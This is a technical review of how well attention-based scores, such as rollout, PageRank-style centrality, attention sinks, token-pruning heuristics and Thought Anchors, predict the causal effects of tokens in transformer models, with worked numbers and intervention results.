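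3. Calculate the gradient of the logit difference through this simplified model, and halve it wherever two varying quantities multiply each other.
4. Multiply the gradient for each component by the change in that component's activation between the two prompts.

With these parts frozen, the gradient sums contributions over every path to the output. RelP is therefore a path sum, like rollout, and uses the same attention weights, but it keeps the matrices and signs that rollout discards.

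The path sum passed tests on the unsimplified model. Arora and colleagues used RelP to rank neurons in Llama 3.1 on four versions of the subject-verb agreement task, such as completing "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" or "has". They selected neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. When they left about 200 selected neurons intact and replaced all the others with their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. When they ablated only the selected neurons, nearly all of the preference disappeared.

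They also repeated one of Anthropic's case studies, in which a model must name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small groups of neurons corresponded to intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and changing their activity changed the answer. This is evidence that the paths in such a graph can correspond to steps the model takes, although a case study doesn't show how often they do.

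RelP also outperformed information flow routes in a direct comparison. Across the benchmark's five tasks for Llama 3.1, RelP and edge attribution patching both had an average CMD of 0.08 (lower is better), compared with 0.59 for information flow routes and 0.74 for random rankings. RelP had the lowest score of any method on the hard science questions, 0.15, but edge attribution patching did better on multiple choice and the easy science questions.

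These results suggest that summing over paths is not itself the problem. A path sum with frozen attention weights can predict the effects of interventions about as well as the best alternatives if its edges include what each component does to the content it passes on. The word-removal tests of Liu and colleagues also support this, since combining layers helped only when the edge weights included gradients.

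However, the comparison between RelP and information flow routes confounds several differences in method. Information flow routes use the similarity between vectors instead of attention weights, and build a circuit one edge at a time from the output instead of summing over paths. RelP also uses a contrasting prompt and a chosen pair of answers. Running rollout with plain attention weights on the benchmark, then adding the matrices, the signs and the contrast one at a time, would show how much each contributes.

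RelP's near-perfect CMD of 0.01 on the indirect-object task in Llama is also hard to explain. The method freezes attention weights, so it should miss components that work by redirecting attention, as the S-inhibition heads do in GPT-2 small. Llama may solve the task differently, or the connections that RelP ranks low may be less important there. CMD also gives little weight to small circuits. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with 1 percent of the edges and everything with 2 percent would still have a CMD of about 0.015. A near-perfect score therefore doesn't guarantee that the method ranks the few most important connections correctly.

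## Why the first token ranks so high, and what it does

In language models that generate text, the first token tends to get a very high centrality score regardless of the text's content, for two separate reasons. The causal mask hides later positions from each token, so scores that combine layers shift towards the start of the text. Most heads also learn during training to give the first token a large weight within each layer, even when it is only a marker for the beginning of the text.

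### The drift towards the start

Suppose a text has four tokens and every position spreads its attention evenly over the positions it can attend to. In a single layer, the fourth position gives each token a weight of 0.25. With three layers, a path down to the input can only stay in place or move left at each step. Of the 20 possible paths from the fourth position, ten end at the first token and only one at the fourth. The table gives the rollout scores for the fourth position for different splits between attention and the residual stream.

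| Layers | Attention's share | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 1/2 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 12 | 1/6 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Attention rollout usually gives the residual connection a weight of one half, which slows the drift toward the first token. After three layers, the scores are high at both ends of the sequence and low in the middle, but after 12 layers the first token has 92 percent of the total.

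Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias in 2020, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved how far it goes. Their theorem covers networks that consist only of attention layers, with limits on the size of the matrices. If $P^{(t)}_{ij}$ is token $j$'s rollout score for position $i$ after $t$ layers, then for every token except the first,

$$P^{(t)}_{ij} \le C\,\big(1 - (j-1)\epsilon\big)^t ,$$

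where $C$ and $\epsilon$ are positive constants. The right side shrinks towards zero as layers are added, so the first token's score approaches 1. The reason is that softmax never makes a weight exactly zero. At every layer, part of each position's score moves left, and none of it can come back.

Restricting attention to a window of recent tokens slows the process but doesn't stop it. If all positions can attend to the first $K$ tokens, the scores converge on those $K$ tokens together. Some models lower an attention score by an amount $m$ for each token of distance. Wu and colleagues show that in these models, the highest-scoring token after $t$ layers is about $t/(e^m - 1)$ positions back. With $m = 1$, that is 7 positions after 12 layers and 14 after 24.

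### How much of the drift is real

The drift is not simply an error in the scores. Path sums equal causal effects in a linear network with fixed attention weights, so there the first token really would dominate the output. An untrained transformer comes close to this case, because its random weights produce nearly even attention. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, worked out the scores for even attention in a long text. With $H$ layers and no residual stream, the score at relative position $x$ (0 at the start, 1 at the end), as a multiple of the average, is

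$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{(H-1)!}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{x}\Big)^{H-1}.$$

With three layers, a token 1 percent of the way into the text has 10.6 times the average score, and a token halfway through has 0.24 times the average. The residual stream adds a spike at the last token. In an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, these predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the output's measured sensitivity to each position.

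Some of the bias also remains after training. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to look up a label in a sequence, with the answer equally likely to be at any position. The networks were still more accurate when the answer came early, and this advantage grew with more layers.

In large trained models, however, rollout exaggerates the bias. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, tested ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They set one token's input vector to zero, keeping its position in the text, and recorded how much the logit of the predicted next word changed. They averaged these changes over many 256-token texts to get a profile of influence by position, then compared it with rollout's profile. They measured disagreement as the average distance the scores would have to move to turn one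 profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. The disagreement was 0.64 for rollout without a residual stream and 0.63 with the residual stream given its usual weight of one half.

They then replaced the half with a share measured separately for each layer:

$$\lambda_t = \frac{\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert + \lVert \text{attention output}\rVert - \lVert X^{(t-1)}\rVert}{2\,\lVert X^{(t)}\rVert},$$

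where $X^{(t-1)}$ is the residual stream before the attention output is added and $X^{(t)}$ the stream afterwards. If the stream has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 2 in the same direction, attention's share is 4/24, or 1/6. The last row of the four-token table shows how much this matters over 12 layers. In the ten models, the measured shares reduced the disagreement from 0.63 to 0.10. Two ways of measuring influence, by zeroing tokens and by gradients, themselves disagreed by 0.06, so there was little left to improve.

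Herasimchyk and colleagues also prove that any constant share for attention, however small, gives the first token nearly all the weight once there are enough layers. The effect depends on the sum of the shares across layers. For 12 layers, that sum is 6 with a share of one half and 2 with a share of one sixth.

They also used rollout to predict how scaling attention would change the influence of the first 26 and last 26 tokens. In six models, they multiplied the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2. The predicted direction was right in all 24 comparisons, though the changes were usually smaller than predicted. In one BLOOM model, multiplying by 0.8 lowered the first tokens' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21.

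This is the best evidence that a correction brings rollout closer to interventions in models that generate text, but it concerns averages over many texts. For half of the models, the calculation used only the mask and the distance penalty, not the content of the texts. A score can match the average influence of the tenth position without showing whether the tenth word matters in a particular sentence.

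The improvement also depends on the model and text length. With 2,048 tokens, using the measured shares reduced the disagreement with gradients from 0.60 to 0.04 in one Qwen3 model, but only from 0.15 to 0.14 in a BLOOM model.

### The direction of the skew in PR-XAI

On the graph that the PR-XAI paper's text describes, the causal mask in GPT-style models would skew scores towards early tokens, as it does in rollout. The graph's edges run both ways, so without jumps the input tokens' scores are proportional to the attention they receive in layer 1. With four tokens and even attention, those totals are 2.08, 1.08, 0.58 and 0.25, so the first token gets 52 percent of the input tokens' combined score and the last gets 6 percent. Azarkhalili and colleagues exclude GPT-style models because they expect a skew towards later tokens. If the walker could only follow the information forwards, that skew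 would appear, but only in higher layers, because no edge would lead into the input tokens and they would all get the same score. The mask is still a good reason to exclude these models.

### Attention sinks

Even attention cannot explain how much weight single heads give the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, introduced the term attention sink for initial tokens that attract a lot of attention whatever they mean. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads in which the first token receives an average weight above 0.3 in texts of 64 tokens. Even attention would give it 0.07. In LLaMA3-8B, 99 percent of heads passed the threshold on ordinary text and 91 percent on random tokens. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, almost 80 percent of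 all attention in a typical prompt went to the first token, according to Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to copy. One head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker that begins the text. The marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream by default. Barbero and colleagues call this default an approximate "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

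The causal mask alone does not produce attention sinks, though Chowdhury calls the structural drift their true origin. Gu and colleagues trained models that had a causal mask but did not require a head's attention weights to sum to 1. At a billion parameters, the proportion of heads with a sink fell from 45 to 2.5 percent, and predictions were only slightly worse. The mask probably explains why the sink is usually the first token, since that is the only token every position can attend to.

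Sinks typically have short value vectors. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) compares the length of the first token's value vector with that of a typical one in the same head and reports median ratios between 0.05 and 0.30 across models. At a ratio of 0.1, a first token with an attention weight of 0.8 contributes less than half as much as the other tokens can with the remaining 0.2.

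Another of Gu and colleagues' training experiments provides the strongest evidence that a sink needs no content. They gave each head an extra position with a trainable key and a value vector fixed at zero, so heads could attend to this position but copy nothing from it. The sink moved there in 73 percent of heads and disappeared from the first token, while the model's loss barely changed (3.72, compared with 3.73). When they instead fixed the extra value vector at a much greater length, the sink moved back to the first token.

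### Removing the token or replacing what it says

A model that writes a long text stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. Xiao and colleagues ran Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens with a cache of only 1,024 tokens. They tested three ways of filling it: with the most recent 1,024 tokens, with the first four and the most recent 1,020, and with line breaks in place of the first four. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing between.

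Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, separated the first token's content from its position. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's vector, so they could change either one. They measured the average attention weight from tokens in the second half of a text to the first position.

| Change at the start of the text | Model | Measure | Before | After |
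|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the first four tokens from the cache | Llama-2-13B | Perplexity | 5.40 | 5,158 |
| Put line breaks in their place | Llama-2-13B | Perplexity | 5.40 | 5.60 |
| Set the first token's own vector to zero | GPT-2 | Attention received | 0.563 | 0.561 |
| Give it the second position's vector | GPT-2 | Attention received | 0.563 | 0.017 |

How much Llama-2-13B relies on the first token therefore depends on the test. The model stops working if the test removes the token, but replacing the token's content has little effect. A high centrality score correctly indicates that the model needs the token, but wrongly suggests that it relies on the token's content. People who ask which words a model used are usually asking about this second kind of reliance.

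Removing the sink does so much damage because the softmax then scales up the other tokens' weights so that they sum to one. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as zero and writes a head's output as $(1 - a)$ times the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, where $a$ is the sink's weight. If $a = 0.8$, the head outputs one fifth of that average, and removing the sink makes the output five times as large. When this happens in most heads at once, the later layers receive inputs unlike any in training.

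Removing the sink also lets information spread further. Barbero and colleagues changed "greatest" to "best" in a text and followed the effect through Gemma 7B. The vectors at other positions changed much more when the text had no marker at the start.

Removing the first tokens degrades some models much more than others. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, it raised perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9 in Falcon-7B, from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, and from 9.6 to 3,360 in Llama-2-7B.

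The line-break test is also an easy one, because the first four tokens of a book carry little information about a passage thousands of tokens later. In a short prompt without a starting marker, the first token may be a word that matters. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that normalization makes the vectors of different sink tokens nearly identical, so the word's content may have little effect even then. But this happens only after the sink has formed, so the word's meaning may still reach other positions in the earliest layers.

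A sink's value vector is not always negligible. *Contribution Weights* (2026) reports that in Llama-8B the sink's value vector points away from those of ordinary tokens, and that setting it to zero in layers 2 to 30 changed the direction of some heads' outputs. These outputs were short vectors, so the effect on the model's answers could be small. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with short value vectors from those with long ones, which can dominate the output at many positions. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites evidence that, in models that process images and text, the sink carries information about the whole input.

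### Which corrections help

The measured residual share corrects the drift, but it was not designed for sinks. People often suggest three other corrections, but there is less evidence for them.

**Normalizing by receptive field.** Abnar and Zuidema advise correcting for how many positions can attend to each token, but they did not test this. Dividing by that number removes only part of the drift. In the four-token example with three layers, no residual stream and perfectly even attention, it reduces the ratio of the first token's score to the last token's from 46 to about 12. Dividing by the scores that even attention would produce removes all of the drift. But it also removes the part of the bias that is real, so it would make the forecast worse in an untrained network. A sink would still stand out, because its weight is far above what even attention gives.

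A researcher can delete the first token, the sink, from the graph and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, but rescaling discards information about how active each head is. Suppose one head gives the sink 0.95 and "key" 0.05, and another gives the sink 0.05 and "cabinets" 0.95. After rescaling, both nouns have a weight of 1, although the first head is almost idle. Deleting the sink without rescaling preserves the difference. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* offers some support for deletion. It found that the tokens with the largest weights gave a better, though still imperfect, picture of a head's output when the sink was excluded, but it did not check this against an intervention on the model. Deletion also rules out any finding about the sink itself. This limits Erel and colleagues' tests of TokenRank, which left out special tokens.

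Weighting attention by the length of each value vector agrees with the replacement experiments, since a token with a short value vector gets a low score and changing its content does little. The correction works less well inside rollout, which rescales each row to sum to 1. If the sink has a weight of 0.95 and a value vector one tenth as long as the others, it still gets 66 percent of the row. The correction also doesn't stop the drift over many layers. In Herasimchyk and colleagues' tests of five models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, the edges already accounted for the value vectors, including their directions. The disagreement with measured influence was still between 0.59 and 0.67 when the residual stream was given the usual share of one half, compared with 0.06 to 0.20 when measured shares were used.

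Value length also mispredicts the effect of removing the sink, because it measures what the sink adds to the head's output but not how much the sink reduces the contributions of other tokens. The formula for blocking an attention edge accounts for both. It multiplies $a/(1-a)$, where $a$ is the attention weight on the sink, by the distance between the head's output and the sink's value vector. If $a = 0.8$, the value vector is zero and the output has length 0.2, the value-length score is 0, but blocking the edge changes the output by 0.8, four times its original length. The formula needs only one run of the model and is exact for a single head, but measuring how much of the change reaches the answer takes a second run.

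## Tests from token pruning and from reasoning traces

Long inputs take a lot of computation, so some systems discard tokens partway through a run, often the ones with the lowest centrality. Discarding a token ablates it, so the model's accuracy afterwards is a test of the centrality score. The token's residual stream is gone from that layer on, but other positions keep whatever they have already copied from it. Pruning therefore tests how much the model relies on a position from that layer onwards, which can be much less than it relies on the input token.

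### PageRank on image patches

*Zero-TPrune* (Wang, Dedhia and Jha, 2023) prunes patches in the image classifier DeiT-S. Its weighted PageRank is TokenRank without random jumps, calculated separately for each head. The scoring starts with equal scores for all tokens and runs for 30 to 50 rounds in the first three layers, 5 to 10 in the middle layers and one in the last three. A single round gives the total attention each token receives, so the last three layers hardly use the graph.

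They combine heads by root mean square, which favours patches that stand out in one head. Scores of 9, 0 and 0 in three heads have the same average as 3, 3 and 3, but their root mean squares are 5.2 and 3. They also ignore heads whose scores vary too much or too little.

In the main comparison, the system kept 80, 70, 70 and 60 percent of the remaining tokens after layers 3, 6, 9 and 11, which left 24 percent at the end. This cut computation by about a third. The table shows accuracy without retraining on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. In the last column, the classification token, from which the model computes its answer, starts with a score $\sqrt{N}$ times as high as each other token's, where $N$ is the number of tokens.

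| What the system discards | Equal starting scores | Classification token starts higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| Random patches | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Patches with the lowest PageRank | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| The same, with the rules for heads | 78.4 | 78.9 |
| The same, plus near-duplicate patches | 78.9 | 79.4 |

Random pruning lowers the score by 3.0 percentage points, and pruning by PageRank avoids 1.2 or 1.8 points of that loss, so the ranking is informative. But the 78.0 percent result would look like much stronger evidence without the random baseline.

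The starting scores affect the results because the walk does not converge everywhere to a unique answer, partly because two of the four pruning steps use only one round. In that round, the classification token's attention counts $\sqrt{N}$ times as much as a patch's, so some of the gain in the last column comes from knowing which token the model answers from.

The walk itself may add little. Wang, Dedhia and Jha tried replacing their whole importance score with average attention received, while still removing near-duplicates. Accuracy was 78.4 percent, compared with 78.9 percent for PageRank with equal starting scores. The rules for heads, which added 0.4 points in the earlier comparison, could account for most of that gap. Using only the classification token's attention weights also gave 78.9 percent. In TokenRank's masking test, a single step of the walk achieved most of the full walk's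 advantage.

Repeating the step can also make a ranking worse. In a picture of a fish, the background patches attended mostly to one another and ended up with higher scores than the fish. Suppose 90 background patches give 2 percent of their attention to 10 fish patches, which give 30 percent of theirs to the background. A background patch then scores 15 percent higher than a fish patch after one round and 67 percent higher after many rounds. Wang, Dedhia and Jha reduce this problem by removing near-duplicates before ranking the rest.

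Redundancy seems to matter about as much as importance for pruning. A rival method that merges similar patches without ranking them by importance reached 78.9 percent with slightly less computation. In a comparison of ways to choose which patch to discard from a similar pair, discarding from the less important half of the tokens gave 79.4 percent, and from the more important half, 78.9 percent. The model could lose highly ranked patches with little effect on performance when similar ones remained.

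### Keeping the most attended tokens in a cache

A language model's cache of keys and values grows with the length of the text. H2O, the method that Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) introduced in *H2O*, limits the cache by scoring token $j$ with its accumulated attention,

$$S_j = \sum_i a_{ij},$$

where $i$ runs over the positions that have attended to it so far. Half of the cache goes to the tokens with the highest scores, called heavy hitters, and half to the most recent tokens.

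"H2O: Heavy-Hitter Oracle for Efficient Generative Inference of Large Language Models" reports tests of the language model OPT-30B on four multiple-choice benchmarks. Average accuracy was 69.2 percent with the full cache and 68.6 percent with H2O at 20 percent of the cache. Keeping only recent tokens gave 44.5 percent, close to guessing.

This comparison may overstate the value of accumulated attention. Keeping only recent tokens also discards the attention sink at the start, which H2O retains, and losing the sink is enough to break some models. The same problem affects another H2O experiment, in which masking the heavy hitters sharply reduced accuracy. The main results have no random baseline.

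With a causal mask, accumulated attention also favours early tokens. *AhaKV* (2025) proves that, under simple assumptions, the expected score falls steadily with position, and proposes summing attention over only the most recent queries. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) instead divides each score by the time the token has spent in the cache.

The random baseline comes from *Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026). In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-3B read prompts of about 1,920 tokens, each with a passage and a question, and then answered with a reduced cache. Garcia scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The model scored 0.315 with the full cache. In the protected versions, Garcia reserved 10 percent of the cache for the start of the prompt and 10 percent for the end.

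| What stays in the cache | 7% kept | 13% kept | 27% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, unprotected | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.035 |
| Most accumulated attention, unprotected | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Random, ends protected | 0.225 | 0.250 | 0.289 |
| Most recently used, ends protected | 0.229 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Most accumulated attention, ends protected | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.298 |

Protecting the ends matters far more than the choice of score for selecting tokens. With the ends protected and 13 percent of the cache kept, random selection achieves 79 percent of the full-cache score and accumulated attention achieves 92 percent. With 7 or 27 percent kept, the two methods differ by less than 0.01.

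The unprotected results show that tokens with little attention can be indispensable. The beginning and end of the prompt contain the instructions, the question and the markers that signal the start of the answer. In a pilot study of 30 prompts, the first token received about three quarters of the attention paid to the beginning of the prompt, while the other tokens near both ends received less than half of what they would get if attention were spread evenly. Ranking by accumulated attention therefore discarded them, and the model began repeating itself. Unlike the version by Zhang and colleagues, Garcia's version of H2O does not appear to reserve half of the cache for recent tokens, which probably explains why it fails where theirs succeeds.

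In Mistral-7B, attention-based scores beat recency by a small but consistent 0.011 to 0.021. On a harder test, Qwen3-4B had to find a fact hidden in 64,000 tokens. When the ends of the input were protected and the cache held 8,192 tokens, selecting tokens by accumulated attention recovered 12.4 percent of the full score, while selecting them at random recovered 14.9 percent. The fact can attract little attention until the question appears, so accumulated attention poorly predicts which tokens the answer will need.

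Some newer methods combine attention with other information. *AhaKV* adds a term based on the value vectors, which should lower the rank of tokens that attract attention but contribute little. According to *ForesightKV* (2026), R-KV combines attention, with a weight of 0.1, and a measure of how similar tokens are to one another, with a weight of 0.9. Neither Garcia's comparison nor the one in *Zero-TPrune* includes a ranking by value vectors, so neither shows how much such a term would improve on attention alone.

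### Random pruning in vision-language models

Vision-language models turn a picture into hundreds of tokens and pass them to a language model along with the user's question. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) describes pruning methods including FastV, which ranks image tokens at an early layer by the attention they receive from the output token, and SparseVLM, which averages the attention they receive from words relevant to the picture. Both scores use one step of attention and don't follow paths through the layers.

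*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) compared several such methods with two simple alternatives, random selection and pooling, which merges groups of tokens. Random selection kept 95.0 percent of the model's original performance after removing 75 percent of the image tokens, and 89.1 percent after removing 87.5 percent. Pooling kept 96.4 and 87.6 percent at the same two levels. The two alternatives beat the designed methods, including FastV and SparseVLM, on nearly two thirds of the benchmarks.

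Later work suggests that the choice of attention weights is part of the problem. *LearnPruner* (Takezoe, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that attention sinks draw the image encoder's attention away from the main objects, and that attention from the question's words to the picture in the middle layers of the language model was a better guide. In *When Text Matters*, Kang, Park and colleagues (2026) also found this attention more informative in the middle layers than in early ones. Their method first selects tokens using the image encoder's attention, keeps some extra tokens until the middle of the language model, and then makes the final choice using attention from the text. Across eight benchmarks and three models, it recovered on average 11.1 percentage points more of the original performance than the best competing methods when pruning 80 percent of the tokens, and 16.8 points more when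 pruning 90 percent.

That improvement may not come entirely from selecting better tokens at the later layer. Tokens that stay until the middle layers have more layers in which to pass on their content before the model discards them, which would help even if the selection were random. Testing a random selection at the same depth would separate the two effects.

Many pruning methods no longer rely on attention alone. The baselines in *How Reliable Is Visual Token Selection?* (2026) include methods that select a diverse set of tokens and methods that combine diversity with attention. The paper's own method also checks how reliable the attention scores are by changing the image slightly and measuring them again.

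### Why a discarded token may still have been used

If a model performs as well after pruning, the tokens it kept are sufficient for the task. The discarded tokens may still have contributed in the full run, since redundant tokens can replace one another. For example, if two patches both show a dog's ear and the full model uses both equally, removing one may not hurt performance. The test would then count the discarded patch's low score as correct, although the full model did use that patch.

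The success of random pruning shows how common this is. In Garcia's test, random selection at 13 percent kept about 11 percent of the tokens between the protected ends but achieved 79 percent of the full score. This was partly because the model had read the whole prompt before discarding anything, so the remaining tokens could already hold information from the discarded ones.

High accuracy after pruning is therefore weak evidence for a score. Higher accuracy than random selection is better evidence, provided both methods keep the tokens that any model needs, such as the attention sink and the end of the prompt. Even then, pruning and explanation have different goals. A pruning method should discard the second of two identical tokens, whereas a measure of what the full model used should score both equally.

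### Thought Anchors

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, in traces that can run to thousands of tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) asked which sentences in such a trace matter most, and compared an attention score with two kinds of intervention. They studied DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 48 layers of 40 heads, on ten hard math problems that it solved between 25 and 75 percent of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, for a total of 20 traces averaging 144 sentences.

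Their score is a form of degree centrality on a graph whose nodes are sentences:

1. For each head, average the attention weights between the tokens of every two sentences.
2. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences, leaving out the next four.
3. Select the heads in which a few sentences receive far more attention than the rest, as measured by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a distribution has extreme values. These are the "receiver" heads.
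4. Average each sentence's attention over the receiver heads.

The same heads tended to qualify on different problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between the kurtosis scores from two halves of the problems. The top 16 heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs. Randomly chosen heads had an average correlation of 0.45, so much of the sentence ranking is common to the model's heads in general.

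Receiver heads attended most to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and little to sentences that carry out calculations.

### Two interventions on a sentence

The first intervention, resampling, lets the model rewrite the trace. Bogdan and colleagues ran the model 100 times from just after a sentence and 100 times from just before it, so that in the second set it wrote a new sentence in that place. They counted only the runs in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The effect of sentence $i$ on a later sentence $k$ is then

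$$P(k \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ kept}) - P(k \text{ appears} \mid i \text{ replaced}),$$

where a sentence with a similar meaning counts as an appearance of $k$. In one trace, the model remarked that a result seemed too large, which raised the probability of it then deciding to go through every step again by 0.32.

Resampling can also measure a sentence's effect on the final answer. One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four and got 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer, 19, declined over the next few sentences. Sentence 13, which proposed converting the number to decimal first, raised that chance sharply. Stopping the model at that point and forcing it to answer would have missed this increase, because the calculation that gives 19 came later.

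The second intervention blocks attention to a sentence in all layers and heads, leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, and measures how much the model's predictions for later tokens change. This comes closer to measuring a direct effect, but it can miss reliance on repeated information. Sentence 32 in the same trace calculates the decimal value 419,430 and sentence 33 repeats it, so the model can still read the number when one of them is blocked. Blocking also puts the model in a state that never occurs in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge.

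Each correlation is the average of the values calculated separately for each trace. The comparisons with the receiver score used the top 64 heads and averaged a sentence's effects on all later sentences except the next four.

| Comparison | Mean Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver score and resampling effect | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver score and blocking effect | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
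| Resampling and blocking, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Resampling and blocking, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The correlation with resampling was positive in 18 of the 20 traces, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Both correlations for the receiver score concern effects on later sentences, so they don't show how well the score predicts effects on the final answer.

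### What a correlation of 0.2 permits

A correlation of 0.22 is too weak to identify which individual sentences have large effects. If scores and effects followed a bivariate normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two random sentences would have the larger effect 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. In a trace of 144 sentences, two or three of the 14 highest-scoring sentences would be among the 14 with the largest effects, compared with one or two by chance.

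The score is more useful for groups of sentences. Under the same assumption, the effects of the top-scoring tenth would average 0.4 standard deviations above the mean. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that the score is useful because it takes so little computation, while resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,000 runs. That total assumes that neighbouring sentences share runs, since the runs that start just after one sentence also start just before the next. Scattered sentences mostly cannot share runs, so resampling only the top-scoring quarter would still take about half as many runs as resampling them all. It would also miss about six in ten of the sentences in the top tenth by effect.

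The true association is probably stronger than 0.22, because the measured effects are noisy. With 100 runs in each condition, a difference between two probabilities can have a standard error of 0.07 or more. If half the variation in measured effects were noise, the underlying correlation would be about 0.31. The two interventions also agree only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20, so no score could match both closely. That correlation is for pairs of sentences, however, so it doesn't set a strict limit for scores that rank single sentences.

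However, some of the association may come from a sentence's position or type. A later sentence competes for attention with a larger number of preceding sentences, which lowers its score, but it is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises the score. Bogdan and colleagues looked for signs that position invalidated their findings and found none, but they corrected for position only by leaving out the four sentences after each one. Planning and doubting sentences scored high on both attention and effect on the answer, as measured by resampling, so sentence type alone might predict the effect as well as attention does. Correlations between attention and effect within each type, with position held constant, would show what attention adds.

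An ablation experiment tested the receiver heads on 32 problems. The intact model was right 64.1 percent of the time. Ablating 256 receiver heads reduced this to 48.8 percent, and ablating the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 52.7 percent. When 512 heads were ablated, more than a quarter of the total, accuracy was 27.7 percent without the receiver heads and 37.3 percent without the other heads. Only the difference at 512 heads was statistically significant. Receiver heads therefore seem somewhat more important than others, but the experiment doesn't show that they matter because of the sentences they attend to most.

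Bogdan and colleagues repeated part of the study on R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Sentences expressing plans or doubts again affected the answer more than calculations did, and again received more attention from receiver heads. But the team did not report the correlations between attention and effects for this model, or repeat the blocking experiment, so the evidence for the score itself still comes from 20 traces from one model.

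### Using the score without the interventions

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) use the attention score alone to find thought anchors, without resampling sentences or blocking attention to them. They want to stop competitors from training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's published reasoning. Their method, TARS, deletes up to 30 sentences from a finished trace. It deletes sentences that express doubt first, then sentences that make plans, then sentences that check earlier work, and uses the attention score to choose within each type.

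Because TARS edits the trace after the teacher has answered, it tests what a student learns from the trace, not what the teacher relied on. In one comparison, deleting random sentences harmed the student much less than TARS did. But TARS also selects by sentence type, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attention score. Deleting random sentences of the same types would control for that. The harm to students also varied, and on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, removing the selected sentences did not lower their accuracy.

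Hartman and colleagues also compared the attention scores of a teacher and a student on the same mathematics traces. The Spearman correlation was 0.70 before the student trained on any of the teacher's traces and 0.78 afterwards. They interpret the increase as a sign that the student inherits the teacher's thought anchors. But most of the agreement existed before training, so it may reflect the wording and position of the sentences. Two models can also attend to the same sentences without relying on them.

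The correlations of about 0.2 offer some support for using the score to choose a group of sentences to delete, since the group should have larger effects than average. But they are too weak to prove that a particular high-scoring sentence was influential. They also come from another model and a small set of mathematics problems, so even the average advantage may not carry over to the new teacher. Resampling a few dozen of the new teacher's high-scoring and low-scoring sentences would test this directly, using a small fraction of the compute needed to resample every sentence in 20 traces.

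## Simulated networks with known causal effects

Bogdan and colleagues had to estimate the effect of each sentence in a reasoning trace from a limited number of runs. In a simulated network, researchers choose the rules by which nodes affect one another and can perturb every node as often as they like, so they can compare centrality with the true effects. The correlation between centrality and influence depends on the rules, ranging from close to 1 in some simulated systems to negative in others.

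### Causal graphs and the networks estimated from them

Psychologists and neuroscientists often estimate a network from correlations between symptoms or brain regions, then treat its most central nodes as promising targets for treatment. Dablander and Hinne (2019), in *Node centrality measures are a poor substitute for causal inference*, tested this practice on artificial data whose causes they knew:

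1. They generated random directed graphs without cycles, with 10 to 50 nodes and densities from 0.1 to 0.9. (Density is the proportion of possible connections that exist.) They used four types: purely random graphs, small-world graphs, graphs in which a few nodes have most of the connections, and geometric graphs, in which nearby nodes are more likely to connect.
2. They gave each arrow a random weight from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A node's value was the weighted sum of its parents' values plus noise.
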